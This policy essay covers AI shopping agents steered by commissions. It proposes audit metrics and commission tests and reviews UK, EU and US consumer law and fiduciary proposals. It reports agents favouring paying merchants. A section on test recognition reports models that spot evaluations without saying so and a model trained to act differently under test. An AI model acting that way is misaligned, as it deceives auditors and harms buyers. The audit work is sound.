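An agent can make a series of reasonable-looking switches that together cost more than they save. Regulators haven't published trading ratios for households, but the brokerage ones are easy to adapt:

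Switching rate = contracts replaced in a year ÷ average number of contracts held

Switching-cost ratio = yearly switching costs ÷ yearly spending on those contracts

For example, an agent manages a household's six contracts, including energy, broadband and phones. Without the agent, the household would spend £3,000 a year on them. In one year, the agent replaces contracts nine times, moving some twice. The household pays £200 in exit fees, loses £100 in loyalty discounts, and spends six hours on setup, valuing its time at £10 an hour.

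Switching rate = 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5

Switching-cost ratio = £360 ÷ £3,000 = 12%

The household needs its bills to fall by 12% to break even. If the agent found £300 of price cuts, it could truthfully report a £300 saving while leaving the household £60 worse off.

As with brokerage accounts, the ratio depends on what is counted. Adding £6,000 of groceries to the spending would lower the ratio to 4%, so the operator should count only contracts that cost something to leave.

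A high ratio is a reason to review a case, but it doesn't prove the agent did anything wrong. If a neighbor pays £180 to leave a £1,200 contract for an equally good one at £600, the ratio is 15%, yet the neighbor is £420 better off in the first year.

Any fixed cutoff would be arbitrary until auditors have reviewed many cases. An operator could begin by reviewing the 1% of households with the highest ratios and a random sample of the rest. The flagged cases would show how often a high ratio is a false alarm, and the random sample would show how many bad series the ratio misses. The reviewer should look back several years, as under the annuity rules, because an agent can also waste money slowly.

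An agent that leaves a household on an overpriced contract has a ratio of zero, so the review should also compare what each household pays with what it could have paid elsewhere, including the cost of switching.

### Simulated customers

An auditor can test the whole system by inventing customers whose needs are clear. The Indian insurance study did this with nine mystery shoppers and 823 visits. Because a purchasing agent is software, an auditor can run thousands of visits and restore the same starting conditions before each one, so the agent can't remember the previous shopper.

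An agent may give different answers even under the same starting conditions. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT a few hours later, only about 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The true overlap is a little higher, because the same phone under two names counted as two products. Still, an auditor can't learn much from a single answer and has to estimate how often the agent makes each choice.

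An auditor could run a simple test of competence by giving the agent pairs of households that differ in one fact. If only one household could pay an unexpected £900 bill, the agent should recommend different insurance to each. If the households differ only in surname, it should recommend the same policy to both.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cautions that simulated customers are not a reliable stand-in for people. One reason is that they volunteer facts that real users leave out. Auditors can reduce this problem by starting from requests that people have typed, which had a median length of eight words in the ChatGPT audit, and by scripting the simulated customers to withhold some facts until the agent asks. Where possible, auditors should score the purchase against the customer's known needs rather than rely on AI judges, which have biases such as a preference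 for longer answers.

### Changing only the commission

The loyalty test for human advisers also works on purchasing agents, with the operator's earnings in place of the adviser's. The agent chooses between two products that suit a household about equally well. In one arm, neither product pays the operator. In the other, one product, picked at random, pays the operator a 10% commission. If the agent chooses that product more often when it pays the commission, the commission is influencing the choice.

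The auditor should change the commission in the operator's fee list, not only in the instructions to the language model, because the operator's ranking software might respond to fees that never appear in the model's input.

Suppose the agent chooses the product half the time without a commission, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 55%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs in each arm:

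*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so an agent that ignores commission would fail the test one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real shift of this size four times in five. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the shift gets smaller.

| Choice of the product without and with commission | Runs per arm |
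|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | About 385 |
| 50% and 55% | About 1,560 |
| 50% and 51% | About 39,200 |

At 10 cents a run, a test with 1,560 runs in each of its two arms would cost $312. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer. With 100 trials per arm, a test would reliably detect a rise from 50% only if the rate reached about 69%.

The runs must be independent. Asking about one kettle 1,560 times would show only how the agent treats that kettle. The auditor needs many different households and products, and should count reworded versions of one request as a single case.

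Matching the runs can reduce the number an auditor needs. The auditor runs the same household and products through both arms and looks at the pairs in which the choice changes. If the choice moves toward the paying product in 10% of pairs and away from it in 5%, about 470 pairs are enough to detect the same five-point shift.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) used matched pairs to measure commission steering by travel agents. One model, instructed to maximize commission, wrote messages selling travel packages. A second model played the traveler and read either that message or a factual description of the same package. A fixed formula then turned the traveler's impressions into a decision. In 12 of 143 pairs, the traveler accepted the package after reading the sales message but not after reading the factual description. The reverse happened in one pair, so the net shift toward acceptance was 7.7 percentage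 points (*p* = 0.003).

However, Liu changed more than the commission, and a sales message may persuade whether or not anyone earns a fee. Comparing messages that the same agent wrote with and without a commission would better isolate the commission's effect. Liu also selected packages that the traveler was close to accepting or rejecting, where a little persuasion matters most, and doesn't claim that real travelers would respond the same way.

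A commission test can also miss a preference that the operator built in earlier by releasing whichever version of the agent earned the most. The auditor would have to check whether the agent favors high-fee merchants over equally good rivals more than earlier versions did, and ask for the operator's records of how it chose which version to release.

### Agents that recognize a test

These tests assume that an agent treats simulated shoppers like real ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from ordinary use, mostly in chats and coding sessions. Given one example of each, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the weakest model and 50% for guessing. Within each company's model family, the newest model did best.

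Auditors can't rely on an agent to tell them when it notices it is being tested. In testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding this awareness.

A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual, and another in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests. An operator could also change an agent's behavior during an audit without the model's involvement, by identifying the auditor's accounts and switching off any steering for them.

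*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some safety tests look artificial because they involve high-stakes tasks that models rarely get in ordinary use. Shopping tests have an advantage because buying a kettle, for example, is an ordinary request. Auditors can make these tests more convincing by using live shops and accounts that have a normal purchase history and aren't disclosed as test accounts.

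A better solution is to run the commission test on real purchases. The operator could give up its commission on a random 1% of requests, remove the fees from every part of its system for those requests, and compare the agent's choices with those in the other 99%. The agent would have no simulated shoppers to recognize. Because the comparison group is so large, about 800 requests without commission would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 55%. A service with 80,000 suitable requests could run the test while giving up very little revenue. The same experiment would be hard to run on brokers, who would notice that their commission had disappeared. An independent auditor would have to supervise the random selection so that the operator couldn't choose which requests to include.

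### Retesting after an update

An audit covers only the version the auditor tested. Kaplan notes that providers often update a model without changing its name. In the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built, one Google update reversed which row of products Gemini favored. An operator should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, its instructions, the ranking software or the way merchants pay. Running the old and new versions on the same requests makes a change easier to detect. Adding a few new requests guards against an operator tuning its agent to pass the old ones.

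Kaplan also recommends checking the test itself. Two batches of answers from an unchanged model should show no real difference, and a deliberately altered model should fail. For a purchasing agent, the auditor could secretly instruct a copy to favor merchants that pay and see whether the test detects it. An auditor who finds no steering should also report how large an effect the test could have missed. With 1,560 runs per arm and equal results, the auditor could rule out a shift of more than about 3.5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

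An auditor should also test the agent at every reasoning setting that customers get, since operators sometimes cut reasoning to save money. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it behaved worse as the harmful share grew.

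Small mistakes in the test software can also distort the results. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight-booking experiment, they found three errors in their own setup that raised no warning, and each changed a reported rate by tens of percentage points. Auditors should publish their code and data so others can find such errors, though they may need to keep some requests secret for the next audit.

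### Who gets access?

The operator's staff can see everything, so they should do the routine checks. *Agentic AI and consumers*, from the UK's competition authority, tells businesses to monitor errors, bias and complaints in real use, with regular human oversight, and to fix problems quickly. But if the operator profits from steering users, its staff have little reason to look for steering. Users are also unlikely to expose it, since they can't see it and each loses only a small amount. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough.

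Researchers and consumer groups can test an agent as ordinary customers. They need to test the product that consumers use, because the version sold to developers can behave differently. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to both versions of ChatGPT less than a second apart, the answers shared only 12% of the websites they cited. For Gemini, the figure was 15%. The researchers couldn't confirm that both versions ran on the same model, so a difference in models may explain part of the result.

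Outsiders can't change an operator's commissions, so the full loyalty test requires the operator's cooperation or a regulator with the power to compel it. The European Union has some of that power over ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits and data access for researchers. But because the designation treats ChatGPT as a search engine, it may not cover everything OpenAI's agents buy.

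An auditor hired by the operator also has a conflict of interest, because it could lose next year's contract if it writes a critical report. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditor and billing the operator.

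## Should the companies behind purchasing agents owe a legal duty to the buyer?

Auditors can measure how much commissions influence a purchasing agent, but an operator has little reason to fear the result unless steering buyers is illegal. Consumer law in Britain, the United States and the European Union already forbids operators from deceiving buyers, but outside financial services it doesn't clearly require them to put the buyer first or to check that a purchase suits the buyer. Two American proposals from 2026 would go further.

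### What consumer law already requires

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in March 2026, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. According to the law firm RPC's summary, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the guidance isn't legally binding, but the legislation behind it is. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to order redress and fine businesses up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court first, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

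One CMA example is a service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends the "cheapest matching deals". The results should match what the customer asked for, and the operator should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks deals, and any links with suppliers. In the phone example, the operator would have to disclose a fee from the rival carrier. But the $85 contract matched the household's request for a lower bill, and the CMA doesn't suggest that the agent should have asked about the signal.

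The CMA also wrote in *Agentic AI and consumers* that an agent that steers people in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to break the law. That comes close to a duty of loyalty, but an operator that gave accurate prices and disclosed its commission would have a reasonable defense, because the law mainly prohibits misleading or pressuring people.

*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), published on October 30, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The DRCF is the forum through which the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications cooperate. On November 16, the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

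The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some agents may need FCA authorization at launch and others may need it later as they develop. The FCA worries most about agents that go beyond giving information to move money or arrange loans. An agent could therefore fall under the FCA's rules when it arranges home insurance but would not when it chooses a kettle.

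In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. Hidden steering fits this definition fairly well, since buyers can't avoid it if they don't know about it. The operator would reply that buyers benefit because merchants' fees pay for a free service. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, anyone who recommends a product should also disclose connections that might affect the recommendation's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guides should apply to AI agents, but note that the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned false advertising, such as DoNotPay's exaggerated claims for its "AI lawyer".

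The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive sales practices. Since May 2022, companies that let people search for products from different sellers have also had to explain the main factors behind their rankings and disclose any payment for a higher place. A larger commission per sale counts as payment if it leads to a higher ranking. The ranking rules were written for lists of search results, so lawyers could dispute whether they cover an agent that shows the buyer one product, or buys it without showing anything. The European Commission planned a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of 2026 to update consumer law for online services.

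### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues, in their August 2026 brief from Stanford, propose that companies that build or run AI agents owe users a duty of loyalty, with at least four obligations:

- The company must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- It must not let the agent steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
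- It may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
- It must get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive fields that a statute would list.

The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated, and only to the delegated task. Genasci Smith and colleagues take this limit from ERISA, the pensions law, which makes a firm a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. They would apply the duty first in fields that are already regulated, such as health care and finance. Home insurance would probably be covered from the start, but phone contracts and kettles would be left until later.

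These obligations also do little about incompetence. An operator could meet all four and still leave the household in the phone example with a bad contract.

Human agents, such as estate agents, already owe a duty of loyalty under the law of agency. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law*, a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and $450, and chooses the $450 offer because its operator has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did that would have breached that duty, so one might expect courts to hold the operator to the same standard.

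Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts probably won't hold that the companies behind purchasing agents owe buyers a legal duty. Software can't be an agent in the legal sense, because the law treats it as an instrument of the person using it. It also has no assets to compensate anyone with. The company probably isn't the user's agent either, since the user would have to control its actions directly, and a user of Meta's Muse has no such control over Meta. They therefore want Congress or regulators to impose the duty, using agency law as a template for its content.

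### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The Stanford brief describes the discussion draft. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee.

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a one-page summary, describes a proposal that would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to admit users' chosen agents on the same terms as the users themselves. Amazon could no longer block Muse outright, although it could set security standards. In return, agent operators would register with the FTC, and their agents would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like" manner.

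Under the June text, Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), an agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an "ordinarily prudent person", keep records that the user can ask to see, and never use the user's data for advertising. Users can't waive these duties, even by accepting terms of service.

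The phone contract would probably violate this text even without a commission. The agent followed the household's directions, but a prudent person would have checked the signal and the exit fees before committing to two years.

The wording has gaps, however. It defines the agent as software and the provider as a separate entity, then prohibits conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent". A commission benefits the provider, and although a court might read the clause to cover both, naming the provider would be safer. The provider must also take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply and is responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, so one bad purchase might have no consequences. Users could complain to the FTC, but the June text doesn't give them a right to sue.

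The bill also doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill doesn't specify how the user, the hotel, the platform and the operator would share such losses.

Enforcement would depend heavily on the FTC. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that in *Trump v. Slaughter* this year, the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire members of independent commissions. An agency under political control would therefore decide which operators could register.

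### Is loyalty the cheapest flight?

Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, argue that AI agents should have a fiduciary duty. Owens runs the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group where Law is a policy analyst. In their example, a loyal agent would find "the cheapest flight that fits your travel criteria", not the one that pays the largest kickback.

This works well if the criteria are complete. Suppose a traveler has a wedding on Saturday afternoon and asks for a flight that arrives by noon that day. She doesn't mention connections because she is thinking about the arrival time. A $310 flight has a 35-minute connection, with a 10% chance that she misses it and the wedding. A nonstop flight costs $350. Both meet her criteria, so the agent buys the cheaper one. But the nonstop is worth the extra $40 if she would pay more than $400 to avoid missing the wedding,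 since 10% of $400 is $40.

In Greenwood's *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, a man named Bob asks for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget, and a loyal agent weighs price, efficiency, reliability and features according to what he wants. It is hard to prove that an agent has done so. Goodman warns that an agent's honest mistake about a buyer's preferences may be hard to tell from favoritism. An operator could book the $350 flight to earn its commission and claim to have been worried about the connection, an excuse that a lowest-price rule would rule out.

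That is a real advantage, but a commission test can expose the favoritism without forcing every traveler onto the cheapest flight. The law could define loyalty as choosing without regard to the operator's revenue, and add a separate duty of care to make reasonable efforts to learn what the buyer needs. The agent that booked the $310 flight was loyal by that definition, but it failed to ask about the short connection, or at least mention it.

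### Would disclosure be enough?

Disclosure is easier to require than a duty of loyalty, and it leaves the choice with the buyer. A buyer who knows that Expedia pays Meta can check another site. Investment advisers can often keep a conflict of interest if the client gives informed consent, so a stricter standard for shopping services may seem odd.

But an investment adviser's client can ask questions and get a second opinion before investing. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for people who have the time and skill to evaluate it, and who have alternatives if they dislike what they learn. People use purchasing agents to avoid spending that time, and in the e-book experiment a warning and labels made no significant difference. Disclosure is still useful to journalists, regulators and competitors, who can look for steering once they know who pays whom.

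The closest precedent for going beyond disclosure is a rule that the SEC proposed in July 2023 and never adopted. The rule would have required brokers and investment advisers to look for conflicts of interest in the technology they used to guide investors, and to eliminate or neutralize any that put the firm's interests first. Suppose a firm uses a trading app to prompt certain customers to trade options, and the software that selects them gives weight to what the firm earns on each trade. The firm would have had to remove that weight or offset its effect, even if it had told customers about it.

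Supporters, led by then-SEC chair Gary Gensler, argued that software can learn what each investor responds to and repeat a conflict of interest across millions of people. Disclosure can't easily keep up with a system that changes constantly and that customers don't understand. Regulation Best Interest covers only recommendations, but an app can encourage trading through its design without making any.

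Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal, and much of the industry opposed it. They objected that it defined technology broadly enough to include a spreadsheet and treated software as creating a conflict if it factored in the firm's interests at all. Firms might have dropped useful tools to avoid the cost of reviewing them. Opponents also thought existing duties were sufficient and investors should be free to accept a conflict after disclosure.

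The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, after its leadership changed. The rule was never tested, so its withdrawal is poor evidence about whether it would have worked. The opponents were right that the definition was too broad, but a law on purchasing agents could avoid this problem by applying only when a buyer has delegated a choice, regardless of what software makes the choice. The argument that existing duties were sufficient is much weaker for purchasing agents, because a company that helps someone choose a phone contract is not held to a best interest standard.

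### Small purchases and large compliance costs

Most purchases are too small to need a fiduciary, but small losses can add up across many users. If an operator's steering costs 10 million users $2 a month each, each user loses $24 a year and together they lose $240 million. Warner's June text suits this kind of harm because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

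A low purchase price is a better argument for limiting the duty of care than for allowing commissions to affect an agent's ranking. Few questions about a kettle are worth the buyer's time, but the operator can keep commissions out of the ranking without asking the buyer anything.

Compliance costs are a more serious objection because many are fixed. If records, lawyers and audits cost an operator $2 million a year, that is 20 cents per user with 10 million users, but $100 per user with 20,000. A demanding duty could therefore leave the market to Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The CMA has warned that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" could stunt growth in Britain. Warner's text may reduce the problem because it lets the FTC accept registration through self-attestation and presumes that a certified agent complies unless someone shows otherwise. That presumption would be worth little if the certifier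 never tested for steering.

A duty could also make it harder to fund agents that are free to use. Davis Wright Tremaine expects operators to move towards subscriptions or flat fees. Suppose every merchant pays an operator a 5% commission on each sale. The operator earns $10 if the agent recommends $200 headphones, $5 if it recommends a $100 pair, and nothing if it suggests repairing the old ones. A flat fee of $5 per purchase removes the incentive to recommend the expensive pair, but not the incentive to recommend buying over repairing. A subscription removes both, but excludes people who can't or won't pay for one. A duty of loyalty could still allow commissions that don't influence the agent's choice.

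Some companies may say that they can't control their models well enough to promise loyalty. Owens and Law reply that this is a reason against releasing the agents, not against regulating them. Their reply is fair if an operator can't keep its own fees from influencing purchases, but it is too strict for ordinary errors. Human advisers make those too, and a duty of reasonable care doesn't require perfection.

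### Advice without an adviser

Financial regulators rely on licenses. Brokers must pass exams, and a regulator can bar them from the industry if they cheat their customers. The threat of losing a career can't deter a purchasing agent, because it is software.

The SEC's case against Schwab over its robo-adviser shows that the law can hold a company responsible. Under Warner's bill, the FTC could cut an operator's agents off from the large platforms by canceling its registration, a penalty many companies would fear more than a fine.

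It is harder to say which company should owe the duty. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that human agency involves one principal and one agent, while trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does. A purchasing agent might run on one company's model, use another's price data, and reach the buyer through a third company's app. The Stanford brief places the duty on both the developer and the company that offers the agent to users. The buyer should at least be able to hold the company offering the agent responsible, because it chose the suppliers and usually negotiates the merchants' fees. That company can recover its losses from a supplier by contract. A developer that secretly trained its model to favor a brand should also be liable, since the company offering the agent might not be able to detect the bias.

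Placing the duty on a company weakens the deterrent for individual employees. An employee who gives commissions more weight in the agent's product rankings has no license to lose and may get a bonus. Britain's financial rules make named senior managers accountable for parts of a firm's business, and a law on purchasing agents could do the same for whoever controls the rankings.

### When the shop's own agent is selling

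A shop assistant owes customers honesty but not loyalty, and customers understand this. Walmart's AI assistant, Sparky, is arguably a shop assistant too. Owens and Law report that Walmart's chief executive told investors in April that shoppers who used Sparky spent about 35% more than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that Sparky made them spend more, because people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it. But Walmart plainly regards larger purchases as a success, which a fiduciary might not.

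Requiring Walmart's assistant, Sparky, to send shoppers to Target would be unreasonable. The duty can instead depend on whether the user has delegated a choice. If Sparky suggests a barbecue menu and the shopper fills the cart, Walmart is selling. But if a shopper tells Sparky to spend up to $100 a week on whatever groceries the family needs, Walmart is also choosing for the buyer. It should then have to choose for the family's benefit from the products it sells, just as a broker may be limited to recommending the firm's own products but must still serve the customer.

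Amazon's Buy for Me has a weaker claim to be a shop assistant because it buys from other retailers on the user's behalf. Goodman reads Warner's draft as requiring Amazon to make Alexa act in the consumer's interest if the consumer chooses it as an agent. Owens and Law compare the problem to that of a real estate agent, who they say can't represent both the buyer and the seller, though many American states allow this with both clients' informed consent. A company that wants to keep selling should have to say so clearly before the user hands over any decisions, and shouldn't advertise its assistant as working for the buyer.

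### One duty for every purchase?

A single duty for all purchases would be easy for buyers to understand, and operators couldn't escape it by relabeling a product. A graded duty would cost less and interrupt buyers less often. But a single duty can also require different levels of care for different purchases. Warner's text applies to every purchase an agent makes on a large platform. It requires the care of a prudent person "under similar circumstances", and a prudent person spends less time choosing a kettle than choosing insurance.

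The drawback of such a flexible standard is that operators find out what it requires only after someone has been harmed. Fixed grades would tell them in advance. The duty of loyalty can be the same for every delegated purchase, while the duty of care depends on how much the buyer could lose, how easily the purchase can be undone, and how much the agent decides alone. A scheme might look like this:

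| Purchase | Stakes | Can the buyer undo it? | What the agent decides alone | Duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 kettle | Low | Yes, by returning it | Which kettle to propose | Match the request and show the full price |
| Household supplies, reordered automatically | Low for each order, higher over a year | Usually | What to buy and when | Keep to a spending limit and review the year's purchases |
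| Two-year phone contract at $85 a month | $2,040 in payments | Only by paying exit fees | Which contract to propose | Ask about needs, compare with the current contract, and confirm |
| Home insurance | Possibly more than the household's savings | Not after an uninsured accident | Which policy to propose | Build a full customer profile, compare alternatives, record the reasons, and confirm |

The price at checkout is a poor measure of the stakes. The phone contract costs only $85 in its first month, but it commits the buyer to further payments. An agent that places 40 orders of $20 a month spends $9,600 a year without crossing a $100 threshold. Grades should therefore depend on the total commitment and the agent's spending over time, or operators could avoid the stricter rules by splitting purchases.

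The Stanford brief grades its consent requirement in this way, applying it to actions with severe consequences that are hard to reverse. *Agentic AI and consumers* likewise suggests mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions. But asking for approval should reduce an operator's duty only if the buyer can see enough to make a real choice, and the household approved the $85 contract without seeing the $95 plan.
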